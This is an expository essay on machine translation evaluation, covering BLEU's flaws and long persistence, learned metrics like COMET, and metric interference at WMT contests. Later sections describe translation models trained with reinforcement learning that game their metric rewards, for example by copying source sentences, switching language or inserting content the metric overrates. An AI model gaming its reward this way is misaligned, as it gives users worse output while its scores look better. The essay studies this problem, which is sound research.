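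The timing also makes benchmarks an unlikely sole cause. They had been central for about 25 years before the narrowing began, and several families of methods flourished in that time. Other things changed in the years before 2013. In 2007 Andrew Ng and students showed that graphics processors could greatly speed up training neural networks. ImageNet then supplied more than a million labelled pictures. Google opened a laboratory devoted to AI in 2011, and Facebook followed in 2013, the year deep learning took off. By 2022 Google, Microsoft and Meta were spending at least $20 billion a year on it, more than three times as much as the US government. Companies with that much data and computing power had good reason to favour large networks, even without a leaderboard. Koch and Peterson include all of this in their history, and Lotfi and colleagues likewise deny that benchmarks were the only cause,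 so the disagreement is about how much weight to give benchmarks. The University of Chicago's *Cultural Evolution and Deep Learning*, a page on Koch's research, calls the move from peer review to benchmarking "pivotal".

Research has also narrowed without common tests, as when work on neural networks nearly died out after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert attacked it in a 1969 book. Linguists dismissed statistical speech recognition as "dumb engineering" until it won DARPA's contests. AlexNet also came from an approach that had lost favour, and a contest made its success impossible to ignore. A shared test can therefore rescue an unpopular method if the test measures what the method does well.

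Comparing subfields could help separate these causes. They all gained access to graphics processors at about the same time, but they adopted standard benchmarks at different times, and some hardly adopted them at all. Someone could track the variety of methods in each subfield across Koch and Peterson's 90,000 papers. If benchmarks caused the narrowing, variety should have fallen faster where one benchmark dominated than in areas where none did, like recommender systems, even at similar levels of industry funding. Variety should also have begun to fall before 2007 in the subfields that adopted benchmarks early. If computing power and money were responsible, deep learning should have taken over at about the same pace in every subfield. Subfields whose problems have clear right answers may attract both benchmarks and deep learning, so the comparison would also have to match subfields on that.

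Even a clear result would not show whether the narrowing did any harm. To find out, researchers would have to give the neglected methods tuning and computing power comparable to what deep learning received, then test them on new problems, including some where data are scarce or users need an explanation. If the neglected methods still performed worse, the field gave up little by moving on. These methods are still available to test. Koch and Peterson note that millions of data scientists and academics use them where training a large network is impractical.

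## How machine translation kept BLEU for two decades

Most sentences have many correct translations, so a program can't check a translation as easily as it checks a label on a message. For a long time people did the checking, which was slow and expensive. In 2002 Kishore Papineni and three colleagues at IBM proposed a substitute, the Bilingual Evaluation Understudy, or BLEU. It scores a system's translation by how much of its wording also appears in a human translation. BLEU became the standard in machine translation within a few years and remained so for about two decades, although the first evidence against it appeared in 2003.

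### Counting shared phrases

BLEU counts *n-grams*, which are sequences of $n$ words. For each length $n$, it calculates a precision $p_n$, the share of n-grams in the system's output that also occur in the *reference*, the human translation. Each n-gram counts as a match at most as many times as it appears in the reference. This rule, called *clipping*, prevents a system from getting a perfect single-word score by outputting "the the the the". If the reference contains "the" twice, that output scores two out of four.

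Precision alone would also reward a system for translating only the few words it was sure of. BLEU therefore has a *brevity penalty*, which lowers the score of output that is shorter than the reference. If $c$ is the length of the output and $r$ the length of the reference, the formula is

$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p_n\right), \qquad BP = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{1-r/c} & \text{if } c \le r. \end{cases}$$

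The exponential is the geometric mean of the precisions. Researchers normally set $N$ to 4 and multiply the score by 100, so one BLEU "point" is 0.01 on the formula's scale.

Suppose the reference is "the drug did not harm the patient", and count only single words and pairs, so that $N$ is 2.

| Output | Words matched | Pairs matched | Brevity penalty | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the drug did harm the patient | 6 of 6 | 4 of 5 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
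| the medicine was not harmful to the patient | 4 of 8 | 1 of 7 | 1 | 0.27 |

The first output scores $\sqrt{1 \times 0.8} \times e^{1-7/6}$, or about 0.76. It reverses the meaning, yet scores nearly three times as high as the second output, which is a correct translation. BLEU gives "not" the same weight as "the", and it does not count "medicine" as a match for "drug".

Papineni's group designed BLEU for whole test sets. The program adds up matches and lengths over all the sentences, often a thousand or more, and then applies the formula. Scored alone with the usual $N$ of 4, both outputs in the table would get zero, because neither shares four words in a row with the reference. Over a whole test set, BLEU's errors on single sentences partly average out. Every system loses some credit for synonyms, and a system that often drops "not" probably makes other mistakes that cost it matches. But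 as with the mislabelled hospital messages, averaging protects a ranking only if the errors affect all systems about equally. A system that tends to rephrase will lose more credit than one that follows the usual wording, however many sentences the test contains.

### Why researchers adopted it

More than thirty years after the ALPAC report, measuring translation quality was still laborious. In the yearly contests that NIST ran for DARPA, two judges scored each translated sentence from 1 to 5 for fluency and again for adequacy, which is how much of the reference translation's meaning it expressed. A developer who tries several small changes a day cannot wait for human scores. Once someone has translated a test set by hand, BLEU can score any number of systems on it with almost no further human work.

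BLEU scores also seemed to match human judgments. In the original tests, they ranked five Chinese-to-English systems much as human judges did, and they distinguished human translations from machine ones. Five systems were a small sample, but NIST's contests soon provided more comparisons, many of them favourable to BLEU.

In 2003 Franz Och published a method for automatically adjusting a translation system's weights to maximize its BLEU score on a practice set. Most leading systems soon used it, so both researchers and their software were optimizing for BLEU. By 2010, according to *NLG Evaluation* (2026), the field expected every translation paper to report BLEU, and human evaluation had become unusual at the main language research conferences, those of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, still used human judges for its contest.

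### Warnings from 2003 to 2022

In 2003, Deborah Coughlin published a large comparison of BLEU with human judgements and found one case in which they disagreed. Coughlin also had preliminary evidence that BLEU favoured statistical systems, which learn from existing translations, over other kinds. *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) gave two much clearer examples of disagreement.

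The first came from NIST's 2005 contest in translating Arabic into English, where the entry that human judges ranked first was sixth by BLEU. One sentence reported that an Iranian official would boycott a conference because Jordan's king had accused Iran of meddling in Iraq. The judges' favourite used "will not attend" instead of "boycott" and "interfering" instead of "meddling", and the judges scored it fours and fives. The entry ranked second by BLEU never mentioned the boycott, and they scored it twos and threes. The two translations had roughly the same number of n-gram matches.

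English speakers had produced the judges' favourite entry by choosing among phrases that a program suggested and then editing the result. The other six entries that Callison-Burch and colleagues examined were fully automatic statistical systems trained on the same texts, and most had used Och's method. Among these six, BLEU accounted for 87 percent of the variation in adequacy marks and 74 percent of the variation in fluency marks. When the judges' favourite was included, the figures fell to 14 percent for adequacy and almost nothing for fluency.

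For the second counterexample, the researchers compared Systran, a rule-based system, with a statistical system they had deliberately weakened by training it on one sixty-fourth of the available French and English text. This left its BLEU score just above Systran's. Three judges then rated 300 sentences from each system, and their ratings showed that BLEU had vastly underestimated Systran.

Callison-Burch and colleagues also explained why a higher BLEU score doesn't always mean a better translation. BLEU checks word order only within n-grams, so an output can be cut wherever two neighboring words don't form a matching pair, and the pieces can be rearranged without lowering the score. In the earlier example, "harm the patient the drug did" matches as many words and pairs as "the drug did harm the patient", so it also scores 0.76. An output of $k$ words with $b$ matching pairs has $k-b$ pieces,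 which can be arranged in $(k-b)!$ ways. One 18-word sentence from the 2005 contest has 40,320 arrangements, nearly all of them nonsense.

Until a better metric came along, "Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research" (2006) recommended using BLEU to track changes to one system, compare systems of the same type and tune weights. It advised against using BLEU to compare very different kinds of systems. It also suggested that researchers use human judges to re-examine ideas that had failed to raise BLEU scores, such as using grammar or working out which sense an ambiguous word has in context. If some of those ideas had improved translation, BLEU had narrowed research in the way that critics of shared tests fear.

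*A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (Reiter, 2018) gathered 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluation from 34 papers. Reiter treated BLEU like a substitute measure in medicine. Doctors may judge an AIDS drug by the amount of virus in patients' blood, for example, but only if studies have shown that this predicts how long and how well patients live. Reiter used thresholds from a German medical institute, which regards a substitute as meaningful only if the correlation is at least 0.70. Most of the correlations for whole translation systems met this threshold, but those for individual texts did not, nor did those for programs that generate text for purposes other than translation.

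The correlations also varied widely under similar conditions. For English-to-German news translation at WMT, the correlation was −0.43 in 2009, 0.83 in 2013, 0.22 in 2014 and 0.78 in 2016. WMT changed its formula for correlation in 2014, which may explain part of the drop that year. None of the 34 papers compared BLEU with the experience of real users outside an experiment. Reiter concluded that developers could use BLEU to weed out bad ideas, but that it should not be the main evidence in a published paper.

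BLEU's high correlations with human judgement were partly due to outliers, as Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) showed in *Tangled up in BLEU*, using the systems entered in WMT in 2019. If one of ten systems is terrible and the rest are close together, almost any metric will rank the terrible one last. That alone can produce a high correlation, even if the metric orders the other nine at random, but researchers usually want to know the order of the good systems. Mathur and her colleagues therefore removed any system whose human score was unusually far from the median. Across 22 English-to-German systems, BLEU's correlation with human judgement was 0.97, almost equal to that of the best newer metrics. Without the two outliers it was 0.81, while the best newer metric still reached 0.93. For English to Kazakh, removing outliers lowered BLEU's correlation from 0.85 to 0.58.

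Outliers do not always raise a metric's correlation with human scores. For Gujarati to English, BLEU had scored the outlier system inaccurately, and removing that system raised the correlation from 0.83 to 0.97. Mathur and colleagues still thought the evidence strong enough to retire BLEU as the standard. Two years later, the organisers of WMT's yearly test of metrics agreed, and gave their report, *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task* (Freitag, Rei and colleagues, 2022), the subtitle "Stop Using BLEU".

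### One name for several scores

Even researchers who trusted BLEU couldn't always compare two papers' scores on the same test, because the scores could be calculated differently. As with "San Diego" in the DARPA speech tests, one cause was disagreement over what counts as a single word. If a translation correctly contains "rich-text", a program that treats it as one word counts one match, while a program that splits it at the hyphen counts two matching words and a matching pair. Programs also differed in how they handled punctuation and capital letters.

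In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, Post (2018) scored the same translations under several common settings. One German-to-English system scored between 31.2 and 33.0, depending on the settings. Across 12 language directions, the average difference was about one point, as large as the improvement many papers claimed for a new method. Adding a second human reference translation had a larger effect, raising one English-to-Finnish score from 22 to 25. One popular English-to-German test set existed in two versions, with 2,737 and 3,004 sentences, and many authors did not know this.

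Readers could rarely correct for any of this. Post tried to find out which settings seven influential papers had used, and could not be sure for four of them, including the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer. Researchers in parsing, which analyses the grammar of sentences, had avoided this problem for almost thirty years because they all used one scoring program.

Post's remedy was a free program called SacreBLEU. It takes a system's output as ordinary text and splits it into words by a fixed rule, the one WMT uses. It also downloads the reference translations, so nobody can alter them by accident, and prints a short string recording every setting. Two scores with the same string are comparable. SacreBLEU made BLEU scores consistent, but it did not make BLEU a better measure of quality, and it could not correct the thousands of scores already published.

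### What 769 papers reported

Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021), in *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, checked how researchers had responded to these warnings. They read 769 papers from ACL conferences between 2010 and 2020, all of which compared at least two translation systems. BLEU appeared in 98.8 percent of the papers, and 74.3 percent used it with no other metric and no human evaluation. For 2019 and 2020 that second share was 82.1 percent, so researchers had come to rely more on BLEU as the case against it grew.

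Researchers had plenty of alternatives. Marie and colleagues counted 108 new metrics from the same decade whose inventors said they matched human judgement better. About 89 percent never appeared in an ACL translation paper other than the one that introduced them. Only two were used in more than two papers. One was chrF, published in 2015, which compares runs of characters instead of words and so depends much less on how a program splits the text.

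Authors also became less careful with BLEU itself. A significance test estimates whether one system's lead over another could be due to luck, typically by drawing many random samples of the test sentences and checking how often the same system stays ahead. The share of papers that included such a test peaked at 65 percent in 2011 and fell sharply after 2016. Most authors judged a lead by its size alone, which can be badly misleading. Marie and colleagues took a strong Japanese-to-English system's output and replaced one sentence with a single word repeated 10,000 times. The BLEU score fell from 25.5 to 18.7, a drop that would normally look decisive, but a significance test correctly showed no reliable difference between the two outputs.

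Before 2015, authors rarely copied rivals' scores from earlier papers. By 2019 and 2020, nearly 40 percent did, often without knowing which settings had produced them. Copying a score also rules out significance testing, because the rival system's translations are not available. The rival system may also have been trained on different data. In an experiment with an English-to-German system, leaving out training sentences longer than 60 word pieces lowered BLEU by about four points; the usual limit might be 100. Papers seldom mention such details. SacreBLEU was gaining users in 2020 but was still far from universal, and some authors compared its scores with scores from other programs, which defeats its purpose.

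In those last two years, 38 papers, or 17.4 percent, each relied on BLEU alone, did no significance testing, copied scores computed without SacreBLEU, and compared systems trained or tested on different data. Their new methods may still have been better, but the published comparisons were not evidence of that. The one improvement Marie and colleagues found over the decade was that authors had begun comparing their systems with stronger ones.

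### What a two-point gain is worth

Most papers claimed gains of one or two BLEU points. Mathur and colleagues compared differences in BLEU with differences in human ratings for all 1,362 pairs of systems from WMT's 2019 contest. A lead of one or two points corresponded to a real improvement in human ratings only about half the time. Even with a lead of three to five points, human judges found no significant difference in about a quarter of the pairs. When BLEU showed no real difference between two systems, people still preferred one of them in half the cases.

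WMT 2024 produced more precise evidence, because professional translators marked the individual errors in each system's output. For each pair of systems, the organisers tested whether the human scores differed significantly, then fitted a curve to estimate the probability of a significant difference at each gap in BLEU. For English to German, that probability reached 80 percent at a gap of 5.4 points, although researchers had long thought readers would notice an improvement of two points.

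The threshold varies widely between language pairs, from 1.4 points for Japanese to Chinese up to 11 for English to Spanish. The Spanish figure is unreliable, since predictions based on it ranged from entirely right to entirely wrong when the organisers left out one system at a time. The test is also strict, because two systems may differ in quality without the difference being significant, and smaller differences would have been detectable with more human ratings. If the question is only which of two systems people prefer, a lead of about 2.3 points is enough for BLEU to be right four times in five, but many published gains were smaller than that too.

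### Why BLEU outlasted the warnings

Coughlin's evidence of BLEU's faults came within a year of the metric's publication, and the two counterexamples came within four. But practice had hardly changed by 2020, so nearly all of the delay came after researchers knew of the faults.

Cost explains the decline of human evaluation, but not why so few authors used chrF, which is as easy to run as BLEU. Since 2018, SacreBLEU users have been able to compute chrF by adding one option to the command.

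Comparability with earlier work is a better reason, and Marie and colleagues suspect it was an important one. The lack of older scores for rival metrics explains why authors kept BLEU, but not why four in five reported no other metric, since they could have added one without losing any comparisons. The comparisons were also less informative than authors believed, because the settings varied so much.

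Habit may explain the rest of BLEU's persistence. Researchers felt they knew what a BLEU point meant, and described gains as small or large as if there were an agreed scale, but they couldn't interpret a rise of 0.01 in an unfamiliar metric. The number of alternatives probably made switching harder. An author who wanted to abandon BLEU had to choose among more than a hundred metrics, most of them recommended mainly by their inventors, and reviewers might not have heard of the one chosen.

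Some reviewers defended BLEU. In a collection of reviews from the 2017 ACL conference, one reviewer was "rather suspicious of the fact that the authors present only METEOR results", referring to a rival metric that gives credit for synonyms. Marie and colleagues write that other reviewers even asked authors to remove metrics other than BLEU. They give examples but no count, so it is unclear how common such requests were, though a few would be enough to make a cautious author include BLEU every time.

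Researchers in natural language generation, where programs write such things as reports from data, still insisted on human evaluation around 2010, even though BLEU was just as easy for them to use as it was for translation researchers. According to *NLG Evaluation*, they could cite research showing that metrics were unreliable for their purposes. A research community can therefore resist a convenient metric, but these researchers had a stronger reason to do so, because BLEU performed much worse on their texts than on translations.

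That difference supports the best defence of BLEU, that it was good enough for the translation systems of its time. Post calls it a boon to the field and credits it, along with larger-scale human evaluations, with guiding fifteen years of improvement. For much of that time, most research systems were statistical and worked in similar ways, and Callison-Burch and colleagues had themselves found that BLEU ranked such systems well. Reiter's review also supports using BLEU to sort good ideas from bad during development. On this view, a field that waited for a clearly better metric before switching would have lost little and kept twenty years of results on one scale.

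The defence works for large differences between similar systems, but less well for a typical paper, whose claim rested on a difference of a point or two. It is also somewhat circular, because BLEU helped to make the systems similar. Developers tuned their systems to BLEU and dropped ideas that did not raise the score, so the metric was bound to look better on the systems that remained than on everything researchers might have built. Finding out how much this mattered would require human evaluation of the abandoned ideas, as Callison-Burch and colleagues proposed.

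The defence of BLEU is weakest from about 2016, when neural networks were replacing the older statistical systems. Reiter warned in 2018 that nobody knew whether BLEU scored the new systems fairly. It would have been sensible to add human evaluation and significance tests then, but authors instead dropped significance tests and copied more scores from earlier papers. Most did not check whether BLEU was still good enough, though they had much less reason to think so than in 2006, when it may well have been.

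### BLEU in 2025 and 2026

There appears to be no count of BLEU's use in translation papers from 2025 and 2026 alone, but earlier counts and recent papers give a fair idea of how common it is. *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics* (Cavalin, Domingues and Pinhanez, 2024) examined 345 papers from four successive years of two leading conferences. BLEU appeared in 98.8 percent of them, the same share as in an earlier study. Only 10.4 percent used COMET, a neural network trained to predict human ratings and now BLEU's main successor.

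BLEU has since lost its position as the main metric, but it still appears in results tables. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) states that BLEU was the primary metric in virtually all papers "until recently". *How to Evaluate Speech Translation with Source-Aware Neural MT Metrics* (2025) refers to the "current dominance" of COMET in ranking systems. It also mentions that COMET scores can be hard to reproduce and compare across papers, much as BLEU scores were.

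BLEU remains popular in research on other kinds of computer-generated text, where the evidence for it was always poor. *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (2024) surveyed 110 papers from two conferences in 2023 and found that BLEU was the most common metric. Of the papers that used it, 63.6 percent gave no details of the program or settings, although SacreBLEU had made that easy five years earlier. A larger survey, *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (2026), analysed 3,334 papers from 2020 to 2025. It uses the term "metric inertia" for the persistence of word-matching metrics alongside newer ones that compare meaning.

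One good reason to keep BLEU is that learned metrics need training data. Cavalin and colleagues point out that these metrics work for perhaps a hundred of about 7,000 languages. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026), which includes languages such as Khmer, reports BLEU and a version of chrF alongside COMET and another neural metric. To compare translations from 2023, 2025 and 2026, the researchers recalculated all their old BLEU scores with a single version of SacreBLEU.

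Cavalin and colleagues also propose improving BLEU for such languages by scoring each sentence separately and averaging the results. The usual method gives long sentences more weight. In their experiments, the averages agreed much better with human judgement. As a check, they drew 1,000 random samples from each test set and averaged the usual BLEU scores of those samples, which should come out close to the test set's own score. But across 492 sets of translations, the usual scores averaged 0.29 and the resampled ones 0.43. A gap that large suggests a mistake in the calculation, so someone should repeat the experiment before researchers change how they compute BLEU.

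## What happened when learned metrics replaced BLEU

COMET, BLEU's main successor, dates from 2020. Like other *learned metrics*, it is a neural network that predicts the rating people would give a translation. Its inputs are the source sentence, the system's output and a human reference. An encoder, which is a language model already trained on text in about a hundred languages, turns each of the three into a vector of about a thousand numbers. Sentences with similar meanings tend to get similar vectors, even in different languages. If the vectors are $s$, $h$ and $r$, the original design joins them into one long list,

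$$[\,h;\; r;\; h\odot s;\; h\odot r;\; |h-s|;\; |h-r|\,],$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A smaller network converts the list into a score. Developers train COMET on translations that people have already rated, many of them from earlier WMT contests, and adjust it until its scores are as close as possible to the ratings.

COMET can give credit for "medicine" where the reference has "drug", and human ratings can teach it that a missing "not" does more harm than a missing "the". In their WMT22 report, the organisers told researchers to stop using BLEU and called neural metrics "better and more robust". But people had rated ordinary translations, so COMET's training gives it little guidance on kinds of output that no rated system had produced.

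### From scoring translations to producing them

Some learned metrics don't need a reference translation. CometKiwi, a relative of COMET, predicts a rating from the source and the output alone, an approach researchers call *quality estimation*. These metrics can score any pair of sentences, and developers soon used them to build systems as well as to compare them.

One use is filtering. Developers score millions of sentence pairs and train only on the best. Another is choosing among several candidate translations from a finished system. In *minimum Bayes risk decoding*, or MBR, the candidates serve as references for one another. From a set $C$ of candidates, the program picks

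$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y\in C}\;\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{y'\in C} M(y,y'),$$

where $M$ is the metric, so the winner is the candidate that scores best on average against the rest. Developers can also use a metric as the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model produces translations and the training makes high-scoring ones more likely.

These methods were common by WMT's 2025 contest. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) counts 36 teams. Eleven reported using MBR, and nine mentioned using quality estimation separately. The organisers supplied CometKiwi scores to help teams filter the training data, then used a larger version of CometKiwi in their automatic ranking.

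### When one metric does both jobs

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, use the term *metric interference* for cases in which the same metric, or a related one, is used both to shape a system's output and to measure its quality. To test filtering, they first drew four training sets of 80,000 sentence pairs from a pool of 10 million, one at random and three with different quality-estimation metrics. They then trained a copy of a small language model on each set. In translation from English to Chinese, each metric gave its highest score to the model trained on the data it had selected. The filtered models also beat the random one on most other metrics, and selection with CometKiwi raised BLEU from 21.7 to 26.2. Filtering therefore probably helped, but it was not possible to tell from the scores which filter was best.

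Choosing among outputs had a stronger effect. The researchers had a translation model called Tower produce 20 candidates for each English text and picked one by MBR. These are the average scores of the Chinese translations, with BLEURT as a second learned metric:

| How the output was chosen | COMET | BLEURT | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding, no metric | 87.22 | 72.89 | 44.46 |
| MBR with COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 40.21 |
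| MBR with BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 39.14 |

A gain of more than one COMET point would normally mean that people prefer the higher-scoring system more than 90 percent of the time. Here BLEURT fell slightly and BLEU fell by four points. BLEU penalises rephrasing, so a lower score doesn't prove that the translations got worse. Pombal and colleagues therefore also looked at individual translations. Their baseline was the improvement from a larger version of Tower, with no metric involved. In that baseline, COMET and chrF, which compares runs of characters, moved in the same direction for more than 70 percent of translations. With MBR they did so for about 63 percent, and translations whose chrF score had not changed gained almost two COMET points on average. COMET scores were similarly inflated relative to human ratings from WMT24.

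Researchers usually evaluate a system with a different metric from the one that shaped it, but this doesn't remove errors the two metrics share. Suppose people would give candidate A 80 points and candidate B 78. COMET overrates B by four points, three for a turn of phrase that every network trained on similar ratings overrates and one for an error specific to COMET. MBR with COMET therefore picks B, by 82 to 80. BLEURT makes only the shared error, so it also puts B ahead, by 81 to 80. Pombal and colleagues found this kind of shared distortion in their data, where choosing outputs with BLEURT also inflated COMET scores, though less than choosing them with COMET did.

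They checked the precaution on a real case. At WMT24 a version of Tower that used MBR with COMET came first by automatic scores in all 11 language pairs, but not by human judgement. For each pair of systems that included it, the researchers calculated *soft pairwise accuracy*,

$$\text{SPA} = \binom{N}{2}^{-1}\sum_{i<j}\left(1-\left|p^{h}_{ij}-p^{m}_{ij}\right|\right).$$

Here $p^{h}_{ij}$ and $p^{m}_{ij}$ are the p-values from tests of whether system $i$ beats system $j$, using human scores and the metric's scores respectively. The result is 1 if the metric and the judges always agree on which system is better and with what confidence. COMET reached 0.828, and the other learned metrics, none of which had been used to choose Tower's outputs, reached about 0.82, so switching to one of them would have gained nothing. chrF was far worse, at 0.60.

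MintAdjust estimates what a system's COMET score would have been if COMET had not influenced its output. It takes translations from a system that did not use COMET and trains a random forest, which averages many simple decision trees, to predict each translation's COMET score from its scores on other metrics. It then applies the forest to the suspect system's translations and replaces their real COMET scores with the predictions. If a translation's COMET score is high but its other scores are not, the prediction is lower than the real score.

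MintAdjust improved only slightly on uncorrected COMET, scoring 0.8278 against 0.8277 in the main test and 0.685 against 0.678 among high-quality systems. One variant, which used only reference-based metrics and learned from all the other systems, reached 0.866, but it was the best of 18 tried on the same contest data, so some of its lead may be luck. The method also requires knowing which metric a developer used, and the other metrics it relies on share some of that metric's errors.

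### The winner by automatic scores at WMT25

In 2025 WMT had too many entries for people to judge them all, so the organisers first ranked them with AutoRank, a combination of automatic scores. For most language pairs, AutoRank averaged two scores from GEMBA, which uses a language model to grade translations, and one each from the learned metrics MetricX, xCOMET and CometKiwi. In the *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), released in August, the organisers warned that the ranking might favour systems that use metrics to choose their outputs.

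Shy-hunyuan-MT, built on a model with 7 billion parameters, came first by AutoRank in every language pair except English to Bhojpuri. Human judges ranked it quite differently. A rank given as a range means that the judges' scores did not reliably separate the system from its neighbours.

| Language pair | Human rank | Language pair | Human rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Korean | 1–3 | English–Ukrainian | 4–5 |
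| English–Italian | 1–4 | Czech–German | 4–7 |
| English–Czech | 2 | English–Icelandic | 5 |
| English–Russian | 2 | English–Estonian | 5–6 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 2–3 | English–Maasai | 6 |
| English–Chinese | 2–4 | English–Japanese | 8–12 |
| English–Serbian | 2–4 | English–Egyptian Arabic | 11–16 |
| Japanese–Chinese | 3–7 | English–Bhojpuri | 19 |

Shy-hunyuan-MT tied for first place in only two language pairs, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the judges' top group in 14. Shy-hunyuan-MT was still strong for its size, winning ten pairs among entries limited to open models of at most 20 billion parameters.

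In their results section, Kocmi and colleagues suggest that the gap may be due to how Shy-hunyuan-MT's developers trained it. The developers used reinforcement learning with two rewards: a larger version of xCOMET, and GEMBA run with the language model DeepSeek V3. AutoRank used a smaller xCOMET and ran GEMBA with two other language models, so at least three of its five scores came from metrics closely related to the rewards. The paper's conclusion mentions bias from MBR instead, but its list of entries does not show Shy-hunyuan-MT using MBR.

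The organisers did not test their explanation, which would have required a copy of the system trained without those rewards. The closest comparison in their results is between two entries based on Command A, a language model from Cohere. One was the ordinary model, and the other was a contest version that had extra preference training and used MBR. Human judges scored both in eight language pairs. AutoRank put the contest version ahead in all eight, but the judges gave it higher scores in six, sometimes by very little, and lower scores in two. For Egyptian Arabic, they gave it 34.6 out of 100, against 74.0 for the ordinary model. Tuning for the contest seems to have improved the translations in some languages and made them worse in others.

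Egyptian Arabic probably exposed a separate fault. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of the dialect, and quality-estimation metrics usually cannot account for which one the user asked for. Shy-hunyuan-MT scored 3.2 for Egyptian Arabic. Learned metrics also can't explain the results for Maasai and Bhojpuri, because the organisers used only a version of chrF for those languages, as nobody had shown that the newer metrics were reliable. Shy-hunyuan-MT also ranked first for Maasai on that version of chrF.

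AutoRank scores also affected which entries the judges saw, usually about 18 per language pair. A good system with poor automatic scores might never have reached the judges.

### Rewards that miss the wrong language

Training on a learned metric can improve translation. An abstract in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation* describes a method that uses a quality-estimation model as a stand-in for human preferences, and human evaluation confirmed the gains. But reinforcement learning gives a model many chances to find outputs that the metric overrates.

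*Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) covers languages with few human translations, where developers often have no reference translations and must use quality estimation as the training reward. It reports that models trained this way can end up repeating the source sentence in some language directions, because the metric may give a copy a perfect score. By contrast, when Kocmi and colleagues tested the metric CometKiwi, untranslated source texts scored 0.23 on average, compared with 0.55 for human translations.

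Other errors are harder for a metric to detect. MetricX scores translations from −25 to 0, where 0 is best. Liu and colleagues show several outputs for an English sentence about gymnastics safety that a model was supposed to translate into Chinese. A Korean translation scored −2.36, better than the model's own Chinese version at −2.91. The Chinese version was poor, since it never mentioned gymnastics and repeated itself, but it was in the right language. The best score, −2.05, went to a Chinese translation that added a clause about athletes not having to worry about safety.

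To prevent this, Liu and colleagues changed the reward to

$$r(x,y)=\begin{cases}-25 & \text{if } y \text{ is in the wrong language,}\\ \text{MetricX}(x,y)+20\,F_1(x,y) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A separate program identifies the language. $F_1$ combines the share of output words that match something in the source with the share of source words matched in the output. Invented text lowers the first share and omissions lower the second. The researchers trained three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on news text in 22 languages, with eight attempts at each sentence. One model's score on a version of BLEU rose from 17.3 to 19.5, averaged across 1,414 language directions. This is better evidence of improvement than the model's higher MetricX score, because BLEU has much less in common with the reward. But the additions only cover faults the researchers had already noticed, and further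 training could produce others.

### WMT26 and language models as judges

For 2026 WMT planned to have people judge every entry except obviously bad outliers. The judges used a new method, contrastive annotation, in which they assess several translations of a text together. The official findings on automated evaluation compared automatic scores with these judgements in eight translation directions. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report from Tencent's translation team, reproduces the results, including soft pairwise accuracy:

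| Automatic evaluator | Kind | SPA |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | language model as judge | 0.924 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | language model as judge | 0.920 |
| chrF | character matching | 0.890 |
| spBLEU | version of BLEU | 0.885 |
| COMET | learned metric | 0.862 |
| xCOMET | learned metric | 0.822 |
| CometKiwi | learned metric, no reference | 0.724 |

A gap between automatic and human rankings therefore remained, and it was widest for the learned metrics that had replaced BLEU. COMET had been far ahead of chrF in the WMT24 comparisons and was now slightly behind, possibly because developers had spent the intervening years optimising for COMET and related metrics. But the WMT24 figures covered only pairs that included Tower, and the references had changed too. WMT (2026) describes the new references as machine translations that people had corrected or that had gone through automatic selection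 and review, which could have affected chrF and COMET differently. The figures are also averages over many pairs of systems, so they do not show whether any one entry did as much better by automatic scores than by human judgement as Shy-hunyuan-MT had in 2025.

Language models are now taking over both of the learned metrics' jobs. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well different evaluators could rank eight translations of each of about 200 English texts from the 2025 contest. Kendall's $\tau$, which is 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one, was at most 0.05 for the quality-estimation metrics in Chinese and 0.09 in Russian. The best language models reached 0.23 and 0.31 by comparing two translations at a time. Human judges disagreed a good deal about the Chinese translations, so no evaluator could have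 come close to 1 there. The team then used one of the best language models, Gemini 3.5 Flash, to choose which translations to enter in the 2026 contest.

Tencent's team built its own language-model judge, TransRubric, and wants an evaluation method "both to measure progress and to guide model development". Using one method for both purposes is how metric interference begins. Such judges may also rate some kinds of translation higher than people would. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), one such judge gave human corrections of machine output an average rank of 1.3, while translations that people had written from scratch averaged 13.3. The corrected versions may be more polished, or the judge may give higher scores to wording that stays close to the source, and only human judgements can distinguish between these explanations.

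Better metrics have changed how systems overfit to metrics but haven't stopped it. BLEU's faults were crude, but anyone could find them by working through the formula, and it gave almost no credit to a Korean sentence when the reference was Chinese. Learned metrics handle synonyms much better, but their faults are hidden in millions of parameters and may appear only after developers have optimised systems for those metrics. WMT found the problem quickly because it still paid people to judge translations. The high agreement between language-model judges and people in 2026 may not last either. If it falls at later contests as more teams train on these judges or use them to choose outputs, that would be strong evidence that the cycle has restarted, provided the references and human scoring method stay the same.

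## Whether fields overfit the tests they share

WMT uses new test texts each year, but in much of machine learning, thousands of researchers spend years adjusting their systems to the same public test items. In theory, such scores can become almost worthless. Studies of image classifiers found that the scores had stayed surprisingly informative, but the evidence on language models is less reassuring.

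### How far reuse could mislead

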